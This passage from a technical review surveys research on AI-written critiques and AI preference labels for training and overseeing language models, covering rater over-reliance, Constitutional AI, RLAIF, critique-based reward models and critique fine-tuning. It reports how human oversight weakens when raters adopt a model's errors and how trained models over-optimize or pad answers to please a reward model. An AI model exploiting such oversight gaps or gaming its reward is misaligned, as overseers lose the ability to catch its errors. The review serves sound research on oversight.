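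The two averages don't show how much the help changed which questions raters got right. Out of a hundred questions, Sonnet alone gets about 35 wrong. Raters without help answered about 13 of those correctly, and raters with help about 7. On the 65 questions that Sonnet gets right, raters' correct answers rose from about 50 to nearly 55 with help, so their errors became more like Sonnet's overall. A second kind of assistance, in which Gemini split a question into parts and filled in most of them, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but also reduced the share of Gemini's errors that raters corrected, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

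Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on a dataset about emotional intelligence. The raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so Sonnet's rationale for the wrong answer was probably more persuasive, or the wrong answer was more plausible to people too.

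Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not prove that the assistance caused the shift. They also classified questions by the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own, which could differ from the advice a rater saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. In both 2026 studies, the assistant proposed answers, and a critic that only objects to a given response might affect raters differently.

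If the pattern does hold for critiques, and the model being trained also writes them, over-reliance would make raters approve more of the errors that this model doesn't recognize. Hiring more raters wouldn't cancel these errors out, because they would all have read the same critiques.

### Critiques of critiques

If a rater can't tell whether a critique is right, a critique of that critique might help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 annotators on mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of them. At the first level, an annotator read two AI answers and gave their own answer. At the second level, the annotator also read two AI critiques of those answers. The third level added two AI critiques of the critiques.

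With answers from the smaller of two Qwen models, annotators got 59% of the English questions right at the first level, 67% at the second and 64% at the third. On mathematics, they got 53%, 56% and 55% right with the smaller model, and 69%, 70% and 66% with the larger one. Reading critiques at the second level helped a little on mathematics and more on English, while the third level slightly reduced accuracy. All these differences are small. Each task had 64 questions, so the declines at the third level amount to one, two or three questions. The results do not establish that a third level is harmful, but they also do not support the hope that each further level makes the task easier.

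### How much depends on the raters

McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform their critic. Their comparison used the contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data, so it is a fair test of whether a critic would improve that data, but weaker evidence about specialists. Jain and colleagues recruited raters for general competence, with no special skill in checking facts, and the raters improved during the study.

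In the first experiment, raters without help were right 75.1% of the time across all 1,918 sentences. In the last, which used a more practised pool, they were right 82.7% of the time. By then the search results and quotations no longer helped on sentences where the assistant had low confidence, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters significantly less accurate.

Jain and colleagues got one of the study's best results by using the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and a majority vote of raters elsewhere. This method was right 89.3% of the time when the raters had no help and 91.3% when they had the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Practice may also account for some of the two-point gain, because the assisted votes came from a later experiment that was open to everyone who had taken part before.

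## Experiments with AI preference labels and reward models that write critiques

In most of the experiments with raters, a person made the final judgement. Developers can also use a model's judgement as the preference label, or train a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score.

Researchers can evaluate these methods by checking how often the model's preferences match human ones on new pairs of responses, or by training a learner on the model's scores and having people judge the learner. The accuracy check takes much less work, but it can miss biases that the learner would pick up. Suppose one model makes random errors on 25% of pairs, and another always prefers the longer response, which is better 75% of the time. Both are 75% accurate, but only the second teaches the learner to pad its answers.

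### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness, though they still used human labels for helpfulness.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against hacking.

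Bai and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of instructions, each expressing one principle. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one pair at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and revised answers, leaving out the critiques and mixing in ordinary helpful answers.

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to a prompt, and a feedback model read both along with a principle and chose the less harmful one. The AI preference label was the probability the feedback model gave each answer, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A reward model learned from these labels and from human labels for helpfulness, and its scores were then used to train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning.

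The standard feedback model wrote no critique at this stage. In a variant, it reasoned step by step before choosing, which made larger models noticeably more accurate on 438 test comparisons. But after this reasoning, the model gave its chosen option a probability close to 1, and models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got the best results by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the direction of each preference but discarded most of the confidence. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, whereas a label of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of only 0.4.

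### Revisions with and without a critique

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques improved the revisions. They had the model revise its answers with and without writing a critique first, then scored both kinds of revision with a reward model trained on human harmlessness labels. Smaller models' revisions scored higher when they followed a critique, but for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, critiques gave at most a slight advantage. That model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

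The wording of the revision instruction may explain this. It listed the kinds of content to remove (harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal). An instruction to remove any errors from the $48 answer would help much less, because the hard part is finding the error. The result therefore doesn't show that critiques are unnecessary for mathematics or code.

Bai and colleagues also did not fine-tune a second model on revisions written without critiques, so the experiment leaves open whether the critiques improved the fine-tuned model. They kept the critiques partly because these might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

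Crowdworkers judged the trained models by talking with them and choosing between their answers. They found the model trained with AI harmlessness labels significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, the trained model was slightly more harmless still and slightly less helpful. Models trained too much became overly harsh or added stock phrases of reassurance, a sign of over-optimization.

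Differences besides the source of the labels could have affected this comparison. The crowdworkers who judged the models were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that avoided the question. The human labels used in training were collected earlier, without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think they rewarded evasive answers. The model trained with AI labels also started reinforcement learning after being fine-tuned on revisions, while the other started from a pretrained model. The experiment shows that a short list of principles can replace human harmlessness labels and still produce a harmless assistant. It provides weaker evidence about whether AI labels are better than human labels collected for the same purpose.

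### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) more directly compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large, using the same pairs of responses. They then used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 model and had people rank the results.

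To label a pair of responses, PaLM 2 Large usually wrote a short rationale and then gave a probability that each was better. Models tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

The rationales made little difference to accuracy. With the basic prompt, agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness and from 69.4% to 70.6% on harmlessness. With a more detailed prompt, the gains were between zero and 0.6 points. Human annotators agreed with one another on about 73–77% of the summary pairs, but this comparison probably favors the model, because Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the annotator had been confident.

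This table gives the share of cases in which people preferred the first learner. The baseline is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels from a model of the learner's size, against baseline | 68% | – |
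| Direct AI scores from a model of the learner's size, against baseline | 74% | 66% |

Neither kind of label had a significant advantage on these two tasks. On harmlessness, people judged 88% of the responses from the learner with AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the learner with human labels and 64% for the baseline. For each task, Lee and colleagues used the prompt that produced the best agreement with human labels. The harmlessness prompt had two worked examples and no rationale, so the study's clearest advantage for AI labels came from a labeler that did not explain its choices.

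The experiments with a smaller labeler show that a labeler's accuracy can be only loosely related to the quality of its learner. On summaries, a labeler the same size as the learner agreed with human labels 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. Yet people preferred its learner to the baseline 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% for the learner trained with PaLM 2 Large's labels. This may be partly because the accuracy measure rounds every label to a yes or no. If a person preferred the first summary and the labeler gave it a probability of 0.49, the label counts as an error, although it hardly affects the reward model.

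Label accuracy still matters to some extent. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues trained two learners that differed only in how well their AI labels agreed with human ones. The learner with the more accurate labels did significantly better, though they caution that a comparison of two learners isn't conclusive.

The direct scores in the last row of the table skip the reward model. The labeler rates each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the score is the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities:

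score = Σ i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10.

If the labeler assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 7 and 0.4 to a rating of 8, the score is 7.4, which the method then rescales to between −1 and 1. On summaries, people preferred the learner trained directly on these scores to the one whose reward model had learned from the same labeler, by 60% to 40%. This may be because a reward model is trained on responses the learner wrote at the start and becomes outdated as the learner changes, while the labeler does not depend on those early responses. The labeler wrote no critiques in this experiment either.

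### Is the labeler just a better teacher?

When a strong model labels responses to train a weaker one, the weaker model may improve simply because the labels pass on some of the strong model's ability. If so, it might learn just as much by imitating the strong model's answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

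At the time, developers of open models often fine-tuned them on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained them on preference labels from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with the prompts in ShareGPT, a popular training dataset. They used 10% of the prompts for fine-tuning and the rest for AI feedback. As a control, they had GPT-4 write an answer to every prompt and fine-tuned the same base models on those answers alone.

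AI feedback raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points for most base models, compared with fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But in the control, models fine-tuned only on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in GPT-4's place. The labeling model also judged the answers to the 805 test instructions used to calculate the win rates. This should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, which makes their failure to win more surprising.

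Sharma and colleagues illustrate a likely cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. A weak learner's answers rank around the 40th percentile and a strong teacher's around the 80th. Preference labels on pairs of the learner's answers move it toward the best answers it already writes, but it seldom writes anything as good as the teacher's typical answer. Imitating the teacher moves it directly to the teacher's level. Preference labels could work better than imitation if the learner sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile, because imitation would not favour those over the teacher's usual ones.

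Lee and colleagues' earlier experiments partly address this. In the helpful-dialogue test with direct scores, the labeler and the initial learner were the same model, so there was no stronger teacher to imitate. Fine-tuning a model on a random sample of its own answers would on average leave it unchanged, yet people preferred the trained learner 66% of the time. The model's judgements must have contained something that its usual answers did not use, as the generation-verification gap would predict. The trained learners also tended to write longer responses, which can bias raters, but the main learners trained with AI and human labels were still preferred to the baseline after a correction for length.

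The same-model result shows that AI feedback can help without a stronger teacher. This is consistent with the control, which covers cases where a stronger teacher is available. In those cases, a developer who wants better instruction-following should first try having the stronger model write the answers. This may also be cheaper, since comparing two responses means reading both. Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback, because people find it much easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones. They also say that AI feedback may be useful for other goals, such as safety.

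### Reward models that read a critique before they score

Critiques can also support human labels instead of replacing them. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a short critique of each response in 5,000 human preference pairs. They added each critique to the end of its response and trained the reward model on the combined text with the usual loss. Scoring a new response also required a critique from the same language model.

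The best critiques greatly reduced the need for human labelling. With a 35-billion-parameter base model, training on 5,000 pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo gave higher average accuracy than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques, so each pair with critiques was as useful as about 40 without. With critiques from Cohere's Command R+, 5,000 pairs were as useful as about 90,000 without critiques, a ratio of 18 to 1. This advantage shrank as the amount of human data grew, and at around 200,000 pairs the reward models with and without Command R+ critiques were about equally accurate.

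These figures are averages over RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The gains were largest on reasoning, where GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy from 72% to 85%. On ordinary chat questions, every reward model trained from this base on 5,000 pairs scored below chance, with or without critiques, while about 10,000 pairs were enough to reach 91%. A good critique therefore does not replace 40 labels on every kind of question.

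Critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat, the weakest of the six critics, lowered the accuracy of a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama base from 55% to 43% on reasoning and from 60% to 39% on safety, though they raised it on ordinary chat. Even fairly good critics did harm when the reward model started from a model that had already trained on many preferences. Five of the six critics lowered its average accuracy on RewardBench, and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques made little difference. A plausible explanation is that such a model could already judge the responses well and now had to allow for a critic that judged them less well.

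All the critiques came from other models, so the reward model might have gained from the critic's overall opinion of each response and not from the explanation. Ye and colleagues checked this by asking Command R+ to score the test responses directly. On reasoning, it scored the better response higher only 7% of the time, or 37% when it wrote a critique first. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many pairs received equal scores, which counted as errors. Part of the 30-point improvement may therefore only mean fewer ties. The reward models with critiques did much better on reasoning than Command R+ did either way, which suggests that combining critiques with human labels is more useful than using the critic's own scores.

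Ye and colleagues didn't train a learner with any of these reward models. They expected more accurate reward models to produce better learners. That is reasonable, but Lee and colleagues' results with the small labeler make it hard to take for granted.

### Reward models that write their own critiques

A reward model that depends on an outside critic can be expensive to run. In 2024, Ankner and colleagues proposed critique-out-loud (CLoud) reward models, which write their own critique of a response and then give a score based on both. The critiques used to train such models usually came from a stronger model, so the method did not help developers who already had the strongest one.

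*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does without the stronger model. In its method, Critic-RM, a model writes ten critiques of each response in a human preference pair, each ending in a score from 1 to 10. Critic-RM discards the pair and its critiques unless the response that people preferred gets the higher average score. The model then improves the remaining critiques, either by summarizing all ten or by rating them and keeping the best two. The 1-to-10 scores are not used after this.

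The reward model learns to write critiques and to predict human preferences at the same time:

loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × preference loss.

The critique loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the selected critiques, and the preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with each critique added to its response. During the first pass through the data, λ is 1, so the model only learns to write critiques. During the second, λ falls from 1 to 0.1, shifting most of the weight to the preference loss. This order suits both tasks because writing critiques benefits from repeated training, while reward models quickly overfit.

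Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM improves accuracy by 3.7–7.3%. The low end of this range compares it with a standard reward model and the high end with Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model used as a judge without further training. These are relative gains, so the advantage over the standard reward model is three to four percentage points. They also retrained earlier designs on the same preference data and the same 70-billion-parameter model:

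| Reward model | Where the critique comes from | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | no critique | 86.4% |
| Ye and colleagues' design | a separate critic | 87.3% |
| CLoud | the reward model | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM | the reward model, trained on filtered critiques | 89.6% or 90.5% |

The two figures for Critic-RM are for summarized and ranked critiques. Because the designs shared their data and base model, the comparison is fairly good evidence that writing critiques makes a reward model more accurate, and that the choice of training critiques matters more than having them. Without the filter, accuracy dropped, most on difficult chat questions. But a 340-billion-parameter reward model that wrote no critiques, trained on other data, had already reached 92.0%, so critiques are not the only way to make a reward model more accurate.

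The filter checks whether a critique's score agrees with a person's preference, not whether its reasons are correct. It also removes the pairs where people could have corrected the critic. These accuracy figures don't measure either problem. If the model consistently approves of adding the 20% back, it will probably score the $48 answer above the $50 one, and the filter will then remove the contradicting human label from the training data.

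Here too, there is little evidence about the models trained on the feedback. Yu and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed model, and Critic-RM picked better answers than the standard reward model did. This is closer to training than a test on prepared pairs, but choosing among 16 ordinary answers tests a reward model much less severely than thousands of updates toward whatever it scores highly.

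### Generative reward models since 2025

CLoud and Critic-RM write critiques but produce the score with a separate numerical output. Other generative reward models include the verdict in the text. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes critiques that end in a rating such as 3 out of 5 or in a statement that one response is better than another. According to the survey, recent research has concentrated on generalist reward models, which handle many tasks and ways of scoring.

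DeepSeek's generalist reward model, introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), first writes principles for judging the responses to a query and then critiques the responses by those principles. Unlike Constitutional AI, which used principles written by people, it writes new principles for each query. To make the reward more reliable, it samples several sets of principles and critiques in parallel and takes a vote among their scores. An additional model, called a meta reward model, improves on a simple vote. In comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters, taking enough samples improved a 27-billion-parameter version more than training a larger model did.

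Earlier attempts at sampling had mixed results. Averaging over 32 critiques raised Critic-RM's accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.9 points, mostly on reasoning and safety. Bai and colleagues saw a small benefit from averaging five samples of reasoning, but when Lee and colleagues averaged several rationales from PaLM 2, its agreement with human labels fell. Sampling may have helped DeepSeek's model but not PaLM 2 because DeepSeek trained its model to benefit from sampling, whereas PaLM 2 had no special training for the task.

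By 2026, according to Lambert, AI judges were used not only to label preferences but also to evaluate models and to supply rubric-based rewards on tasks without verifiable answers. Researchers have also returned to combining human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues had found that this gave no gain over human labels alone, though they suspected that other ways of combining them might work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats an AI label as a biased estimate of the human one. It describes new methods that combine many AI labels with a few good human ones, with guarantees for recovering human preferences.

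A reward model can give a correct score with a bad explanation. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that in CLoud and Critic-RM the critique is mainly a by-product of the reward and isn't written to help improve the response. This matters little if the learner receives only the score, but critiques reused for revision or direct training also need correct reasons.

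*EnGRICH*, from October 2026, includes a method for examining the reasons separately. A language model splits each critique into individual claims and quotes the passage that supports each one. It keeps vague praise and unsupported assertions, leaves out bare verdicts, and does not see which response people preferred. Researchers can then match the claims with the points people made about the same responses. A reward model that picks the right response for a reason no person gave would do badly on this test, even though it would score well on RewardBench.

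## Fine-tuning experiments with critiques and revised answers

A reward model, however accurate, gives the language model only a score, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it on text. Developers can train it on a revised response and discard the critique, as Bai and colleagues did in the first stage of Constitutional AI, or train it on the critique itself.

### Training on the revision

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, taught GPT-3 to summarize Reddit posts using critiques that people had written. Annotators read a model's summary of a post and described its most important shortcoming in their own words. The method then has three steps:

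1. A language model reads the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five revised summaries.
2. The same model judges whether each revision improves on the original summary in the way the critique asked, and the researchers keep the revision with the highest probability of a "yes".
3. GPT-3 trains on the post followed by the chosen revision, without the original summary or the critique.

People preferred GPT-3's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time after it was trained on 5,000 revisions, 28.9% after training on 5,000 human-written summaries, and 27.3% after training on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the advantage of training on revisions over human-written summaries could be due to chance. The revisions still did surprisingly well, given that the human-written summaries were generally better. Scheurer and colleagues suggest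 that revisions are easier for a model to imitate, since GPT-3 already assigned them a higher probability.

The critiques accounted for only part of the improvement. When the model revised a summary without a critique, people preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with a critique and 69.1% with the selection step. The critiques affected what the model changed, since revisions fixed the annotator's main complaint 49.6% of the time with the critique and 30.8% without it. But the fine-tuning comparison did not include a model trained on revisions written without critiques, which is the same gap as in Constitutional AI.

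Critiques and preference labels also worked well together. When a reward model trained on people's preferences picked the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned GPT-3, the chosen summaries beat human-written ones 50.8% of the time, a higher rate than either kind of feedback achieved alone. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a later version of this research, applied the method to code. The method raised the share of a set of short programming problems that a 6.1-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt from 22% to 36%, a better result than training on programs that people had repaired.

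The method needs a model that can follow a critique. In a test where the critique named the offensive words to remove from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the next largest version. Small models have improved a lot since 2023, so the model size needed is probably much smaller now.

### Keeping the critique in the training text

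In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced the human critics with a stronger model. In their method, Self-Refinement Tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2 answered 25,000 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo listed the weaknesses of each answer, suggested improvements, gave a score from 1 to 10 and wrote a better answer. About 22,000 examples remained after filtering.

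The learner then trained to produce the full sequence of answer, critique and revision from the instruction alone, and it continued to critique and revise its own answers after training. In a second stage, it answered, critiqued and revised without GPT-4 Turbo. When it scored its revision above its first answer, the two formed a preference pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

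On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, the 70-billion-parameter learner's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.6% to 20.2% after the first stage and to 25.8% after the second. A model of the same size trained with DPO on a public preference dataset reached 16.5%.

These gains are hard to attribute to the critiques. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the critiques and judged the benchmark answers, and the answers became about 70% longer. The reported scores are for revised answers, so the trained learner had a second attempt, unlike the untrained one. Hu and colleagues credit the language feedback with most of the success, but their main results don't include a learner trained only on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions.

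In the second stage, the learner had to rely on its own critiques. This stage raised the average score on four benchmarks by 1.6 points for the 13-billion-parameter learner and 1.0 point for the 70-billion-parameter learner, but lowered it by 1.0 point for the 7-billion-parameter learner. This fits the measurements in *Mind the Gap*, where the smallest models could not judge their own answers well enough to improve.

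### Training on the critique alone

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained a model on critiques without revised answers. The model reads a question and an answer, which is often wrong, and learns to write GPT-4o's critique of that answer. The tests measure how well it answers questions directly, although the fine-tuning never trains it to write answers.

The training data had 50,000 questions from educational websites, most of them on mathematics. For comparison, the same base models were also trained on three kinds of answers instead. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

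| Training text | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers, over half of them wrong | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Answers that GPT-4o wrote | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, because GPT-4o is the teacher in both. Sharma and colleagues found that preference labels from a strong model added little for a learner that could imitate the strong model's answers. In these two rows, critiques beat imitation by 3.5 to 11.8 points.

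In further tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.0% with critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, still above the 50.4% it got from imitating GPT-4o. It scored 55.2% with critiques about as long as ordinary answers, so the advantage did not come mainly from extra text. Critiques of the learner's own answers gave 55.1%, slightly less than critiques of answers from the websites, so the method doesn't seem to depend on correcting the learner's particular mistakes. The critiques also did not have to be perfect, since Wang and colleagues found inaccuracies in about 20% of the 50 they read.

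Models trained this way can still be poor at checking their own work. When Wang and colleagues had them critique and revise their answers during testing, the models did worse than when they answered directly. They overlooked real errors and objected to correct solutions.

The benchmark averages are somewhat rough. One of the six tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves its score by 3.3 points, and the researchers chose which version of each model to report by its score on a sample of problems from another of the tests. There is more uncertainty about what the model learned from the critiques. A detailed critique of a wrong answer may also work through the right method, and this experiment cannot separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the solution it contains.

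### Putting the feedback before the response

Critique fine-tuning can fail badly when the critiques are short. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, using one- or two-sentence comments from GPT-5-nano on a solution's correctness, clarity and length. The model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Perhaps it learned to write short verdicts instead of solutions.

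Their own method, the feedback-conditional policy, reverses the order. The comment goes into the prompt, before the query, and the learner trains to write the response that received that comment. A bad response can then be useful training data, because the learner sees it labelled as bad. Once trained, the learner gets a prompt that begins with praise and writes the kind of response that would earn it. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained learner would follow

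P(response | query, praise) ∝ P(response | query) × P(praise | query, response).

Suppose the learner answers the shirt problem with $48 in 60% of attempts, the correct $50 in 20%, and $32 in 20%. If the critic praises the correct answer 90% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time, the probabilities that the learner gives each answer and the critic praises it are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.02. Conditioning on praise raises the probability of $50 from 20% to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

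The first round of training raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% reached by training on the correct responses alone. Still, the learner had clearly learned what the comments meant. On one benchmark, it got 68.5% of problems right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained a comment calling the response incoherent.

A second round helped much more. The learner wrote new responses to prompts that began with praise, GPT-5-nano commented on them, and the learner trained on the responses with these comments. Accuracy rose to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano. The result depended on the training settings, and a run with one update per batch instead of four reached only 35.3%. Praise for conciseness made responses keep getting shorter and training unstable until the researchers removed such comments.

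Luo and colleagues collected their first round of data by choosing one correct and one incorrect response to each query, which requires some check of correctness, although they say that their method needs no verifier. Their result is good evidence that comments can replace scores from the same critic with little loss in performance, but not that the learner learned more from the comments than from the scores.

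### Changing only the form of supervision

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the value of the critic's words more directly. They kept the learner's attempts and the critic's annotations the same and changed only what the learner trained on at the steps it got wrong.

The learners were agents, models that act over many turns by calling tools and sending messages. In the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and has to follow a written company policy. In WebShop, it searches an online shop and must buy a product that meets every requirement in a request. The learner attempted each training task 16 times. The critic, Google's Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every step and, for each mistake it found, wrote a one-sentence critique and the action the learner should have taken.

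Zeng and colleagues train an agent to critique its mistakes and then correct them, a method they call critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning. Suppose a customer asks for a later flight, and the agent changes the booking at once, although the policy requires it to confirm the extra cost first. A common approach is to remove the mistake and train the agent to ask for confirmation at that point. Zeng and colleagues instead leave the mistake in the conversation and add a fixed message saying that a coach has flagged it. They then train the agent to write the critique, such as "I changed the booking before the customer agreed to the cost", followed by the message asking for confirmation. At steps the critic approved, they train the agent to repeat its own action, with a tenth of the weight.

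The experiment compared four kinds of supervision:

| Variant | What the learner reads | What it trains to write |
|---|---|---|
| Action distillation | the conversation before the mistake | the corrected action |
| Correction only | the conversation, the mistake and the flag | the corrected action |
| Critique only | the conversation, the mistake and the flag | the critique |
| Critique and correction | the conversation, the mistake and the flag | the critique, then the corrected action |

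Action distillation did worse than training on the critique and correction in all eight settings, despite the apparent advantage of training the learner in the same kind of situation it faces in testing, with no coach and no flag. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each learner completed.

| Task and learner | Untrained | Action distillation | Critique and correction | Correction only | Critique only |
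|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ², Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 46.6 | 37.0 | 42.6 |
| τ², Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| τ², Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| τ², Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 62.6 | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
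| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 58.9 | 37.1 | 54.8 |

The average advantage over action distillation was 8.4 percentage points. Much of this came from Nemotron on WebShop, where the advantage was 27.3 points, while the other seven settings averaged 5.6. Critique-only training also beat correction-only training in every setting, by an average of 5.0 points, or 3.1 without Nemotron on WebShop.

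The critique-only result is more surprising because these learners never trained on the corrected action, yet they did better than the correction-only learners, who saw it in full. A critique can still imply the right action. For example, "I searched without the requested color" makes it clear that the next search should include the color.

The full method adds a critique to the correction-only method and words the flag differently. Adding the critique raised success by about 7 points on average, or 5 excluding Nemotron on WebShop. Keeping the mistake in the conversation alone raised Nemotron's success by 5.5 points on both sets of tasks, but made almost no difference on average for the Gemma learners.

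The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. The tests used 60 τ² tasks and 100 WebShop requests, so a difference of one or two points in a single setting means little. The results also depended heavily on the weight on approved steps. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the full method's score by 7.2 points with one learner and 5.6 with another. The reported comparison of weights covers only the full method, so action distillation might have done better with a different weight. Critiques also give the learner more text to train on at each mistake, and no variant controlled for this with irrelevant text of the same length. However, Wang and colleagues' result with short critiques suggests that length is not the whole explanation.

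### What the critic knew

The critic in this experiment had privileged information. On τ² it saw the correct reference actions, the evaluation criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions, and on WebShop it saw which product the agent was supposed to buy.

This matters most for the settings in which Gemma 4 31B was both learner and critic. Training on its own critiques and corrections raised its success from 65.1% to 69.4% on τ² and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop, which was 2.7 and 1.4 points better than action distillation. Tayal and colleagues' worry that self-critique is circular does not fully apply here, because the critic could compare each step with information that the learner lacked. The result shows that a model can turn a reference solution, where one exists, into useful lessons for itself. After a second round of critiques and training, the model fell back to 65.4%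 on τ², almost its starting point, although every learner gained on WebShop.

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of privileged information by having the critic review the three smaller learners' same τ² attempts without it. Success after training was 7.5 points lower on average without the information, with drops of 12.4 points for Gemma 4 E2B, 7.4 for Gemma 4 E4B and 2.6 for Nemotron. Shortening the critic's detailed instructions but keeping the privileged information lowered success by only 2.7 points on average.

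The critic's feedback was still useful without privileged information, since all three learners did better than before training. But both Gemma learners did worse than they had with action distillation from the informed critic. This drop has several possible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. Without the reference actions, the critic may flag the wrong steps, explain real mistakes badly or propose the wrong corrections.

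The experiment also did not include action distillation with an uninformed critic, so it cannot show whether the critique's words still add something beyond the corrected action when the critic has to work out what went wrong without being told. A critic that replaces a human rater on an essay or a piece of advice would usually have to do this.

The other fine-tuning experiments have a similar limit. Their critics were people or models stronger than most of the learners, and many of the learners had 7 billion parameters or fewer. There is now fairly good evidence that small learners with such critics learn something from explanations that they do not learn from answers or corrected actions alone. Hu and colleagues' second stage comes closest to testing a learner without outside help, but that learner had already learned from GPT-4 Turbo how to write critiques.

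### Copying the critic instead

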